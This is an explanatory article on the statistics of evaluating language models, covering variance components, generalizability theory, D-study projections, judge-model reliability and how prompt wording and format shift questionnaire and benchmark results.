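An error bar shows how much a result would likely change if someone repeated the test, so its width depends on what differs in the repeat. If the questions, wording and judge stay the same, the result varies only through sampling noise. Another laboratory would write its own questions and choose its own judge, so its result could differ by much more.

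### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call a factor *fixed* when the tester is interested in its specific levels, such as the presence or absence of a threat, and *random* when its levels represent a larger set, such as five paraphrases of an instruction. Only random factors widen the error bar. For a fixed factor, the tester reports the result at each level, or an average with stated weights.

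The same factor can be fixed or random, depending on the question. If a company will use one judge model to monitor its product, the judge is fixed and its quirks are part of what the company wants to know. If the judge stands in for any competent reader, it is random, one of many possible judges, and another might have given a different rate.

The questions in a test can also be treated as either a fixed list or a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a sample from a larger, unseen population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all similar questions. According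 to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual error bar, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

### How a variance component relates to a Sobol share

A *mixed model* contains fixed and random factors together. With items and wordings as random factors and everything else held constant, it is

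$$Y_{iwr} = \mu + a_i + b_w + (ab)_{iw} + \varepsilon_{iwr}$$

The terms are the overall mean, an effect for item $i$, an effect for wording $w$, their interaction, and the sampling noise in replicate $r$. The model treats each effect as a random draw. The variances of these draws are the *variance components* $\sigma_i^2$, $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_{iw}^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

If the tester draws items and wordings independently, this is a functional ANOVA over the two populations, and the components are the variances of its terms. The Sobol indices of wording are then

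$$S_w = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_{iw}^2}, \qquad T_w = \frac{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_{iw}^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_{iw}^2}$$

Many studies include the noise in the denominator, which makes both shares smaller.

These indices describe every wording in the population, whereas those in the invented sycophancy test described only the levels in the table. The difference can be large. In that test, the two framings have average rates of 0.40 and 0.20, and the framing term has a variance of 0.0100. If the framings and personas were random samples from larger sets, the tester would divide the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of levels, which gives 0.0200. Subtracting 0.0128, the amount that the interaction with two randomly chosen personas would add on average, gives an estimated component of 0.0072.

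Most studies estimate components by *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which finds the variances that make the observed differences most probable, accounting for the averages being estimated from the same data. In a balanced design, REML gives the same estimates as the subtraction above unless subtraction would make a component negative, which REML doesn't allow.

Messing used REML to estimate variance components from 72,000 calls, covering 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, with five wordings, three temperatures, three models and eight replicates. For the accuracy of any one model, the components are about 0.101 for items, 0.003 for wording, 0.011 for the interaction between items and wording, and 0.028 for the residual. The item and wording components include the item and wording effects specific to that model. Wording has a first-order index of 0.03 and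 a total index of 0.12, so it looks unimportant.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* is the branch of psychometrics that estimates variance components and uses them to judge and design measurements. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. The first step is to name the *object of measurement*, which is what the test is supposed to tell apart. A school exam is meant to measure differences between pupils, so the pupil is the object of measurement and differences between markers are error.

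Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, applied the theory to language models that score documents. Seven models from different developers read 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls and rated each for qualities such as sentiment and political risk. Averaged over 13 measures, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others on average, and 32.2% came from models scoring particular transcripts differently.

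How much of this counts as error depends on the use. To rank transcripts, a model's general tendency to score high doesn't matter, because it shifts every transcript equally. The *G coefficient* therefore leaves it out:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{tm}^2/n_m}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the transcript component, $\sigma_{tm}^2$ is the transcript-by-model component (with any noise) and $n_m$ is the number of models averaged. To decide whether a score exceeds a threshold, the general tendency does matter. The *dependability coefficient* $\Phi$ includes it:

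$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + (\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{tm}^2)/n_m}$$

With one model, the average components give $G$ = 0.52 and $\Phi$ = 0.34, where $\Phi$ is the transcript's first-order share. With seven models, $G$ rises to 0.88 and $\Phi$ to 0.79. Using 0.80 as the standard, Boustanifar and Mansouri found the seven-model average reliable enough for rankings on ten of the 13 measures, but for score levels on only five.

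The same distinction applies to behavioural evaluations. An evaluation can be good enough to rank two models by sycophancy but not to tell whether a model's sycophancy rate is below a 5% threshold, or the reverse.

### Projecting the error of another design

A *D-study* (decision study) takes the estimated components and projects the precision of designs that nobody has run yet. Each random component contributes its variance divided by the number of levels averaged over, and an interaction is divided by the product of the numbers for its factors:

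$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{iw}^2}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_i n_w n_r}$$

The table applies this formula to the MMLU components, for a test that asks 200 questions once each with a single wording.

| Component | Variance | Share of a single answer's variance | Divided by | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
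| Items | 0.101 | 71% | 200 | 14% |
| Wording | 0.003 | 2% | 1 | 81% |
| Item × wording | 0.011 | 8% | 200 | 1% |
| Residual | 0.028 | 20% | 200 | 4% |

Wording accounts for 2% of the variance of a single answer but 81% of the variance of the score. A small share for wording in a published decomposition therefore does not justify using only one wording.

These 200 answers have at least three defensible standard errors, depending on what a repeat of the test would change. If the questions and wording stay the same, only the residual variance contributes, and the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. Allowing for new questions raises it to 2.6 points, which is what the usual formula gives. Allowing for a new wording as well raises it to 6.1 points. The usual formula's result is 57% smaller than this last figure, the same gap that Messing reports for this benchmark.

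Adding questions can't bring the standard error below 5.5 points, because it shrinks every term in the table towards zero except wording. The usual error bar would keep shrinking towards zero, even though the score might be several points off. Messing simulated this with the prompt, judge and temperature effects set to similar sizes. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000.

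Using more wordings reduces the standard error, even without more calls. Asking all 200 questions in each of five wordings takes 1,000 calls and cuts the standard error from 6.1 to about 3.4 points. Giving each question just one of the five wordings, with 40 questions per wording, takes the original 200 calls and cuts it to about 3.6. The crossed design is necessary for estimating the variance components, but once a tester has them, spreading the same 200 calls across wordings achieves most of the reduction.

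### Total evaluation error in a safety benchmark

*Total evaluation error* is Messing's name for a framework that combines a mixed model with D-study projections. The full model is

$$Y = \mu + a_i + b_w + t_h + c_m + (ab)_{iw} + (at)_{ih} + (ac)_{im} + (bt)_{wh} + (bc)_{wm} + \varepsilon$$

The four single-factor terms are for item, wording, temperature and model. Items and wordings are random. Temperature and model are fixed, because testers choose them deliberately from a short list, but their interactions with items and wordings are random. The model term can represent either the system that answers the questions or the judge that scores the answers, but not both.

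The main demonstration uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an organisation with which Messing is affiliated. Four models each answered 36 hazardous prompts, and the 141 replies left after three exclusions are the items. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) marked every reply safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five wordings of the judge's instructions and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

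The interaction between items and judges is the largest component, at 43.9% of the total variance. The judges agreed on most replies but disagreed about the borderline ones. The residual contributes about 28% and differences between items about 18%, while prompt wording and temperature each contribute under 5%. Using one judge instead of averaging all three would roughly double the variance of the overall safety rate.

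The wording of the judge's instructions matters little here. The replies stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't measure how much rephrasing a hazardous prompt would change the tested models' behaviour. The 141 items are also less varied than their number suggests, since they come from 36 prompts.

Messing projected the standard error of 360 possible designs. Using three instructions and three judges without replicates cuts the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five instructions, three judges and eight replicates, costs 120 times as much as the design with one of each and cuts the standard error by only another 3%.

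In the paper's 23 April 2026 version, the usual standard errors were 43% too small in the safety test and 41% too small in a related test where judges rated the political slant of replies on a five-point scale. Nominal 95% intervals from a single configuration contained the full-design average 80% of the time for safety and 49% of the time for slant.

On MMLU, Messing simulated three ways of allocating the same budget: one wording with three replicates, one wording without replicates, and a split chosen by D-study. The D-study split halved the typical error of standard single-wording testing. Most of the advantage comes once the budget covers all 200 questions, because the D-study split can then add wordings, while the single-wording strategies have no useful way to use the remaining budget.

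A third test compared judges with people. Nine human raters compared 50 replies about state institutions for favourability towards one country or another. Single configurations of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement, and 73% of the single configurations scored lower than that. Averaging therefore protected against choosing a poor configuration, although the best single configuration still matched the human majority more often.

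### Comparing models with a judge

Many evaluations exist to compare models, and then the object of measurement is the tested system. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, took this approach with 350,000 judgments. On three public sets of open-ended questions, 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) answered, and nine judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5, three times each. A fourth set consisted of questions chosen because they separated systems well. With $s$ for system, $i$ for item and $j$ for judge, the G coefficient is

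$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_i n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_i n_j n_r}}$$

A judge's general leniency doesn't count as error here because it raises every system's score equally. The error does include $\sigma_{sj}^2$, the variance from particular judges favouring particular systems. Adding items doesn't reduce this term, so with one judge the coefficient can't exceed $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2)$, however many items are used.

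For MT-Bench, one of the public sets, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges. Three judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, were included to stress-test the method. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.798, just under the usual standard of 0.80, and the other sets had ceilings from 0.83 to 0.93. Reaching 0.80 on MT-Bench with 30 items would take 25 judges similar to the full group, or five similar to the current models. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the tester says which judges it covers.

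The ceiling applies only if the judge is a random factor. A developer who wants to know which system a specific judge prefers can treat the judge as fixed and find out by testing enough items, but the conclusion would apply only to that judge.

Changing the scoring method helped more than adding judges. Anand rescored the same MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers. On matched data, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of to score each one, raised the ceiling to 0.986, although this test had only 11 systems. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often in these comparisons when their answer came first, so a tester who uses them has to run both orders.

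Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that each test could detect, defined as 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. On MT-Bench with 30 items and one judge, it was 0.63 points on the five-point scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. The comparison is approximate because those papers used other judges and often other scoring instructions. The threshold is also low, since a true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time. The difference would have to be about 43% larger to have an 80% chance of being detected.

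A D-study estimates which additional calls would help most, and the answer depends on the design the tester already has. The advice to add judges before items is therefore compatible with Messing's finding that doubling the items was the best single improvement to the safety test. Messing's starting design already averaged three judges and treated their general leniency as fixed.

### Advice from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

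NIST recommends that evaluators choose between benchmark and generalized accuracy, state the statistical model behind their error bars, and disclose its assumptions. It presents *generalized linear mixed models* as one promising approach. For right-or-wrong answers, these are logistic regressions with random effects. Keller and colleagues fitted them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but it required more assumptions.

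The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark had the same average accuracy, about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the tested language models were fairly consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied between questions. When judging whether arguments were valid, they were less consistent on each question, and their accuracy varied less between questions. A tester who can't write new questions would gain more from repeating the existing ones on the second task.

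*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends *hierarchical Bayesian* models for data with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions within subject areas. These models use *partial pooling*, which moves the estimate for a group with little data towards the average of similar groups and leaves the estimate for a group with plenty of data close to its own average. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which matters when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. They advise analysing individual results instead of averages, checking that the fitting procedure has converged, and reporting an interval for every estimate.

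In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The raw average is 78%, mostly because there were five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two areas, at about 65%. The right figure depends on how much coding and reasoning should each count, which the tester has to decide.

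Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can mistake a lack of data for equality, because a very wide interval from a handful of results would contain almost any other. An interval for the difference between the models avoids the problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, recommends such intervals, calculated item by item so that shared noise cancels out. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

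Bayesian models also need a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The examples in *HiBayES* use a prior under which the standard deviation between subject areas is probably below 0.2 in log-odds, or about five percentage points near a rate of 50%. If a factor has only two or three levels, a prior this narrow can largely determine its estimated variance component. A tester who wants to publish variance shares should check whether they hold under a wider prior.

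Using a logistic model, which measures differences in log-odds, can also change the shares a lot. When Messing refitted the AILuminate data with a logistic model, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and when a rate is that close to 100%, a small change in the rate is a large change in log-odds.

### How far to trust the components

A variance component is hard to estimate from a few levels. If wording effects follow a normal distribution and other noise is negligible, the 95% interval for the wording variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate with three wordings. The interval is about a third to eight times the estimate with five wordings, and about 0.6 to 1.8 times with 30.

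Messing recommends at least three wordings because the bias in simulations was under 4% with three or more. Low bias means that estimates are about right on average over many studies, but any one study can be far off. Messing also found that intervals based on three levels of a factor contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time instead of 95%, and recommends a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new data from the fitted model to see how much the estimates vary. If most of the error comes from wording and there are three wordings, a simple 95% interval should extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

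An estimate of zero can be especially misleading. In the political-slant data, the estimated wording component was 0.000, but its interval extended to 0.018. The component for differences between items within a category was 0.880, which adds 0.006 to the variance of an average over 150 items. If the wording component were 0.018, it would add three times as much variance to a test with only one wording.

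Pilots are better at showing where to add model calls than at predicting the final error. When Messing projected the political-slant results from 30 of the 150 items and three of the five wordings, the pilot correctly identified the largest variance component for both scoring methods. Its projected variance was within 6% for paired comparisons but 26% too low for the five-point ratings. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so a separately collected pilot would probably have been less accurate.

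The levels of a random factor must also measure the same thing. Wordings should differ in vocabulary and sentence structure but share the task, the answer format and any instruction to reason first. Otherwise the variance component mixes sensitivity to wording with real differences between tasks, which is why Żatuchin's three brand prompts couldn't represent a larger set. Wordings can also be too similar: a language model wrote Messing's paraphrases, and people would probably have produced more varied ones, so Messing treats the wording components as lower bounds.

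Judges can fail this condition too. When the three political-slant judges had to choose between two replies, one picked the first reply 5% to 15% of the time, another 22% to 34%, and the third 55% to 71%. The average was 34%, which doesn't describe any of the judges well. A wider error bar would only hide this disagreement, so the tester needs to find out what causes it.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the judges share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate teaching quality from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variance in the error. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and combining their ratings worsened the match with pupils' learning. A D-study of those ratings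 could project a small standard error for their average even though the average was misleading about how much pupils learned.

### What an evaluation report should state

Anand audited 227 papers that used a model as judge to compare systems, and only about one in five stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Even a stated number of runs can mislead. In Anand's experiment, a gateway between the researcher and the models at first returned saved responses for 99.8% of the repeated calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

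For a behavioural evaluation, a useful report would contain:

- the exact prompts and judge instructions, the versions of the tested model and the judge, the temperature, and whether any software reused saved replies;
- the number of items, wordings, judges and replicates, and how the tester chose them;
- which factors are fixed and which are random, with the result at each level of the fixed ones and the weights behind any average;
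- the variance components as variances, with intervals, and whether they describe rates or log-odds;
- an interval for the difference, item by item, wherever the report compares two models;
- how many configurations the tester tried before choosing the one in the headline.

Variances are more useful than percentages because another tester can put them directly into the D-study formula. The number of configurations tried also matters, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. In a simulation based on the political-slant ratings, Messing found that trying ten configurations and reporting the best would add 0.26 points to the score on a five-point scale.

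A report should state which conditions its error bar covers. For the 200 MMLU questions, it could give a standard error of 1.2 points for the same questions and wording, 2.6 points for new questions, and 6.1 points for new questions in a new wording. Readers could then use the standard error that fits their decision.

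## How much do wording and format move questionnaire and benchmark results?

Published estimates of the prompt's share of the variation in results run from 4% to more than half. Part of this range comes from real differences between models and tasks. The rest comes from researchers' choices about what to include in the total variance, how different to make the prompts and how to score the replies.

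### Personality questionnaires

Researchers often give language models personality questionnaires, usually after telling the model which persona to adopt. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answers depend on this persona and how much on the rest of the prompt. They used the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements about broad personality traits, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers traits such as narcissism. The model rates its agreement with each statement on a five-point scale.

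The design crosses five factors with five levels each:

- the persona, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding;
- the wording of the persona's description;
- the instruction that explains the task;
- the wording of the statement, such as "Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say";
- the symbols for the answers, such as 1–5, I–V or A–E.

Only the persona is supposed to affect the answer. Schwager and colleagues ran all 5⁵ = 3,125 configurations for each statement on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They read the probability of each answer directly, so the results contain no sampling noise, and each configuration gives a distribution over the five ratings instead of a single number.

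To compare two distributions, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. If one prompt makes the model certain of a 3 and another makes it certain of a 4, the distance is 1. If the second prompt shifts only half of the probability from 3 to 4, the distance is 0.5. On the Big Five, which was answered on a five-point scale, two prompts with the same persona but different wording or format were 0.50 to 1.05 points apart on average, depending on the model, even though such changes should make no difference.

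The distances also give a share of variance for each factor:

$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2, \qquad R_k^2 = \frac{SS_T - SS_W(k)}{SS_T}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the answers in configurations $i$ and $j$, and $N$ is 3,125. $SS_W(k)$ is the sum of the first calculation done separately within each of the five levels of factor $k$. If the answers were single numbers and $d_{ij}$ the difference between them, $R_k^2$ would be eta-squared and, in this balanced design without noise, the first-order Sobol index. The distance-based share extends this to whole distributions, but it can in principle be negative because Wasserstein distances don't always behave like straight-line distances.

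In most of the models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the statement. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the symbols. In the smallest models, the persona explained almost none of the variation. It explained a larger share as model size grew, but even at 14 billion parameters, wording and format together explained more of the variation than the persona did for some statements.

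Schwager and colleagues summarise this with an *artefact share*. They add up the shares of the four factors that shouldn't matter, then divide by that sum plus the persona's share. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

The artefact share compares the combined effect of four artefacts with the effect of the persona alone, so a share above 50% does not mean that any one artefact matters more than the persona. If all five factors had equal effects, the share would be 80%. Suppose that for one statement the persona explains 20% of the variation and the artefacts explain 2%, 15%, 3% and 10%. The artefact share is then 30 / 50 = 60%, although the persona has the largest single effect. This calculation leaves out the other 50% of the variation, which comes from interactions. The combined effect is still relevant to a researcher who uses a single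 prompt, because that prompt fixes all four artefacts at once.

### Political and cultural questionnaires

The Political Compass Test turns answers to 62 propositions into an economic and a social coordinate, each between −10 and +10. *Navigating the digital spectrum* applied the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with no persona or with one of five political personas. The study also varied the numerical precision of the models' weights. For each combination of model, precision and persona, it sampled 300 of up to 134,400 possible configurations.

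The effect of each factor is reported as a standard deviation in compass points. Language had one of the largest effects, often 0.5 to 0.8 points. The instruction, the introductory text, the order of the options and the wording of the persona had statistically significant effects on both coordinates in every model except the smallest. Precision had the smallest effect. With 5,400 configurations per model, almost any real effect would be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the significance tests.

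Option order can produce what looks like a political view. A model that always picked the first option in the standard order would score about +4.36 on the social axis, which counts as strongly authoritarian, without responding to any of the propositions. The study cancelled this bias by averaging over four arrangements of the options and their labels. With this averaging, a model that ignores the content scores at the centre and can look moderate. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre, and its individual answers leaned in the expected political direction exactly as often as chance would predict.

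*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* used ten survey questions to place 12 models on a map that plots countries by their values. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

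For each model and question, the researchers also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation across repeated calls plus the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. Its denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers to that question. The ratio had a median of 0.87 and exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

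A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that noise and wording account for more variance than the differences between models, because standard deviations from independent sources don't add the way variances do. If each part of the numerator is 0.6 times the denominator, the ratio is 1.2, but the two variances sum to only 0.72 times the variance between models. The denominator also depends on which models are compared, so adding one with very unusual answers would make all the others look more reliable.

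A low ratio across the panel can hide a model whose answers are unstable. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of 0.57, one of the lowest, partly because four models always gave the highest score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the 29 alternative prompts differently from the reference prompt. Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer this question and a similar one about abortion under every prompt. Counting those refusals as identical answers would have made the model look perfectly reliable, so the researchers left them out.

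Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also affect reliability. In an earlier run, the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, because one model kept refusing the original question. Restoring the original wording lowered the median ratio for that question from 1.45 to 0.95.

### Benchmarks with right answers

*Brittlebench* applies changes to prompts that should leave the right answer the same, including typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, an added persona and paraphrases. It tests six open models and two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. A judge model checked 2,400 questions altered by typos and other word-level changes, and about 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer.

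Some trivial changes had large effects. Putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0%, while padding with spaces had almost no effect. Typos lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered the Qwen models' scores by about a point at most, but lowered GPT-5's by up to 5.7. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

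The developers split the variance of correctness, $Y$, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \text{item}]) + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{item})]$$

One part of the variance comes from some items being harder than others. Another part, the variation within an item across versions of the prompt, made up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

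The within-item share corresponds to a total index for the prompt, plus any sampling noise. It includes both the prompt's average effect and the item-specific effects that cancel out in the average, so it can be large even when a model's overall accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two prompts. It gets 70 right both times, 10 wrong both times, 10 right only under the first prompt and 10 right only under the second. Its accuracy is 80% under both prompts, so the prompt's first-order index is zero. But the result changed on 20 questions, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average within-item variance is 0.05. The total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, which makes the prompt's share 31%.

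The prompt's share of the variance also depends on which questions are included. Removing 50 of the 70 questions that the model always gets right would raise that share from 31% to 42%, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. In the actual results, changes to the prompt produced more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the other four benchmarks, most of the variance came from differences between items.

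Wording had a first-order index of only 0.03 in Messing's MMLU results. Much of the gap between this and the *Brittlebench* result comes from how the effect of wording is defined. Messing's components for wording, the item–wording interaction and the residual add up to 29% of the variance of a single answer, and two-thirds of that 29% is residual. *Brittlebench* also used rougher changes than Messing's paraphrases and included weaker models, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

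### An open-ended task

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 replies to each from every model, 12,000 in total. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and each reply's score was the average over its ideas. They also measured *fluency*, the number of ideas in a reply.

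They estimated variance components with a mixed model that treats both models and prompts as random factors:

| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated replies | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The interaction share for fluency is what the other three leave over.

The share of variance attributed to repeated replies depends on the unit being scored. A reply contained about 48 ideas on average, and averaging their scores removes much of the random variation between ideas. If Haase and colleagues had decomposed the scores of individual ideas in the same replies, the share for random variation would have been larger and the prompt's share smaller.

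### What goes into the total

The 36% for originality describes a situation in which both the model and the prompt vary. Someone who has already chosen a model faces a different total, because differences between models drop out. For a typical model, the variance between prompts is the prompt component plus the model–prompt interaction. This gives several defensible answers to how much the prompt matters:

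| Share that belongs to the prompt | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, all variation in the total | 36% | 4% |
| Average effect, without sampling noise (first-order index) | 41% | 6% |
| Average effect plus interaction, without noise (total index) | 54% | 23% |
| Average effect plus interaction, for one typical model, with noise | 82% | 31% |

The last row is the most useful for a developer who writes prompts for a single model. If the prompt accounts for 82% of the variation in originality, changing the prompt will usually change originality more than asking for another reply. The first row suits a reader who wants to know why published originality scores differ.

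The other studies use different totals again:

| Study | What counts as the effect of wording or format | What the study compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Schwager and colleagues | The average effect of each of four factors | All variation for one statement and model, including persona and interactions |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum* | A standard deviation for each factor within one persona | The spread between personas and the model's own uncertainty |
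| *Brittlebench* | Every change in correctness within an item, including noise | That variation plus differences between items |
| Haase and colleagues | The average effect of the prompt | All variation, including differences between models and noise |
| *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* | The standard deviation across prompts, plus that across repeated calls | The spread between models |

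Because of these differences, a 36% share in one study and a 50% share in another don't show that the second group of models is more sensitive to prompts. A variance or standard deviation in the original units, such as accuracy points or compass points, is easier to compare if the tasks and the prompt changes are similar.

### How different the prompts are

A factor's variance grows with the square of the distances between its levels. In the invented personality example, doubling every difference between the personas would quadruple the persona's variance. If nothing else changed, the artefact share would fall from 60% to 27%.

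Schwager and colleagues took their personas from a general dataset rather than choosing them for contrasting personalities. It is hard to tell from someone's taste for yoga and photography whether they are manipulative. The personas' weak effect on Short Dark Triad scores may therefore come from the descriptions as much as from the models, as the researchers themselves suggest.

The political personas, by contrast, were designed as opposites. Gemma 3 12B had an average economic coordinate of −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. In a test with only these two personas, equally weighted, persona would contribute a variance of 51.6. A language effect with a standard deviation of 0.8 points would contribute 0.64, or about 1% of the two combined. If the tester held the persona fixed, its variance would disappear, and the same language effect could account for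 the largest share of any factor.

Of the ten creativity prompts, one was a plain baseline and five used recognised prompting strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or that it should avoid generic ideas. The other four made minor changes to the baseline: a paraphrase, a formatting rule, a different order of information and some typing errors. Three of the strategies clearly raised originality, while the minor changes produced about the same scores as the baseline. A study with only the baseline and the minor changes would probably have found that prompts explain very little of the variance. None of the ten prompts was designed to get more ideas out of the model, which helps to explain the 4% for fluency.

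In *Brittlebench*, the default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error. Few people make that many typos, so the resulting variance is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary mistakes. The accuracy of two large open models fell almost steadily as the number of typos increased.

### Crossed and nested prompts

Haase and colleagues used a *crossed* design, in which every model received the same ten prompts, so they could separate the prompts' average effect from prompt effects that differ between models. If each model had received its own ten prompts (a *nested* design), they could have estimated only the two effects combined, about 48% of the variance in originality.

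Paraphrases are nested within questions, since a reworded chemistry question can't be used for an item about history. Schwager and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing each statement separately, so that each of its wordings is combined with every persona, instruction and set of symbols.

*Brittlebench* has features of both designs. Each question gets its own typos, but all questions get the same types of change. Its variance formula treats all the changes as nested, so the share doesn't distinguish a change that lowers accuracy overall from one that alters which questions the model gets right. The average accuracies suggest that both occur. Quotation marks had a large general effect, lowering Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points. Paraphrasing lowered it by at most 0.6 points, so any substantial variance from paraphrasing must come from effects that differ between questions or from noise.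 A crossed analysis with the type of change as a factor could measure the general and question-specific effects separately.

### Does rigid scoring inflate prompt sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity. According to Schwager and colleagues' summary of the argument, researchers rely too much on exact matching and on the probabilities of fixed answers. With such scoring, a prompt that changes only the format of the replies can appear to change the model's ability.

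Some results in *Brittlebench* fit this explanation. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around it, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.7% on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, below the 25% that random guessing among four options would score. The scorer accepts an answer only inside a specific tag, so many of these replies probably contained no valid answer.

Code tests are less clear-cut. When the developers split words in programming problems, the models copied the broken words into their code, as in "return numbe r", so the program wouldn't run even if the logic was right. Strict scoring gives no credit for sound reasoning in such cases, but a user would also find the code useless, so the failure isn't merely an artefact of the scorer.

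Scoring only the most probable answer, like setting the temperature to zero, can also exaggerate small changes in probability. If two wordings give "agree" probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the recorded scores are 1 and 0.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* measured this effect by recalculating the coordinates of its four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. At lower temperatures, less of the variation came from the spread of probability across answers and more came from the prompt, while the total stayed roughly the same. The shift was large in the Qwen models and small in the Gemma models, whose probabilities were already concentrated on one answer. The scoring rule therefore partly determines how sensitive to prompts a model like Qwen appears.

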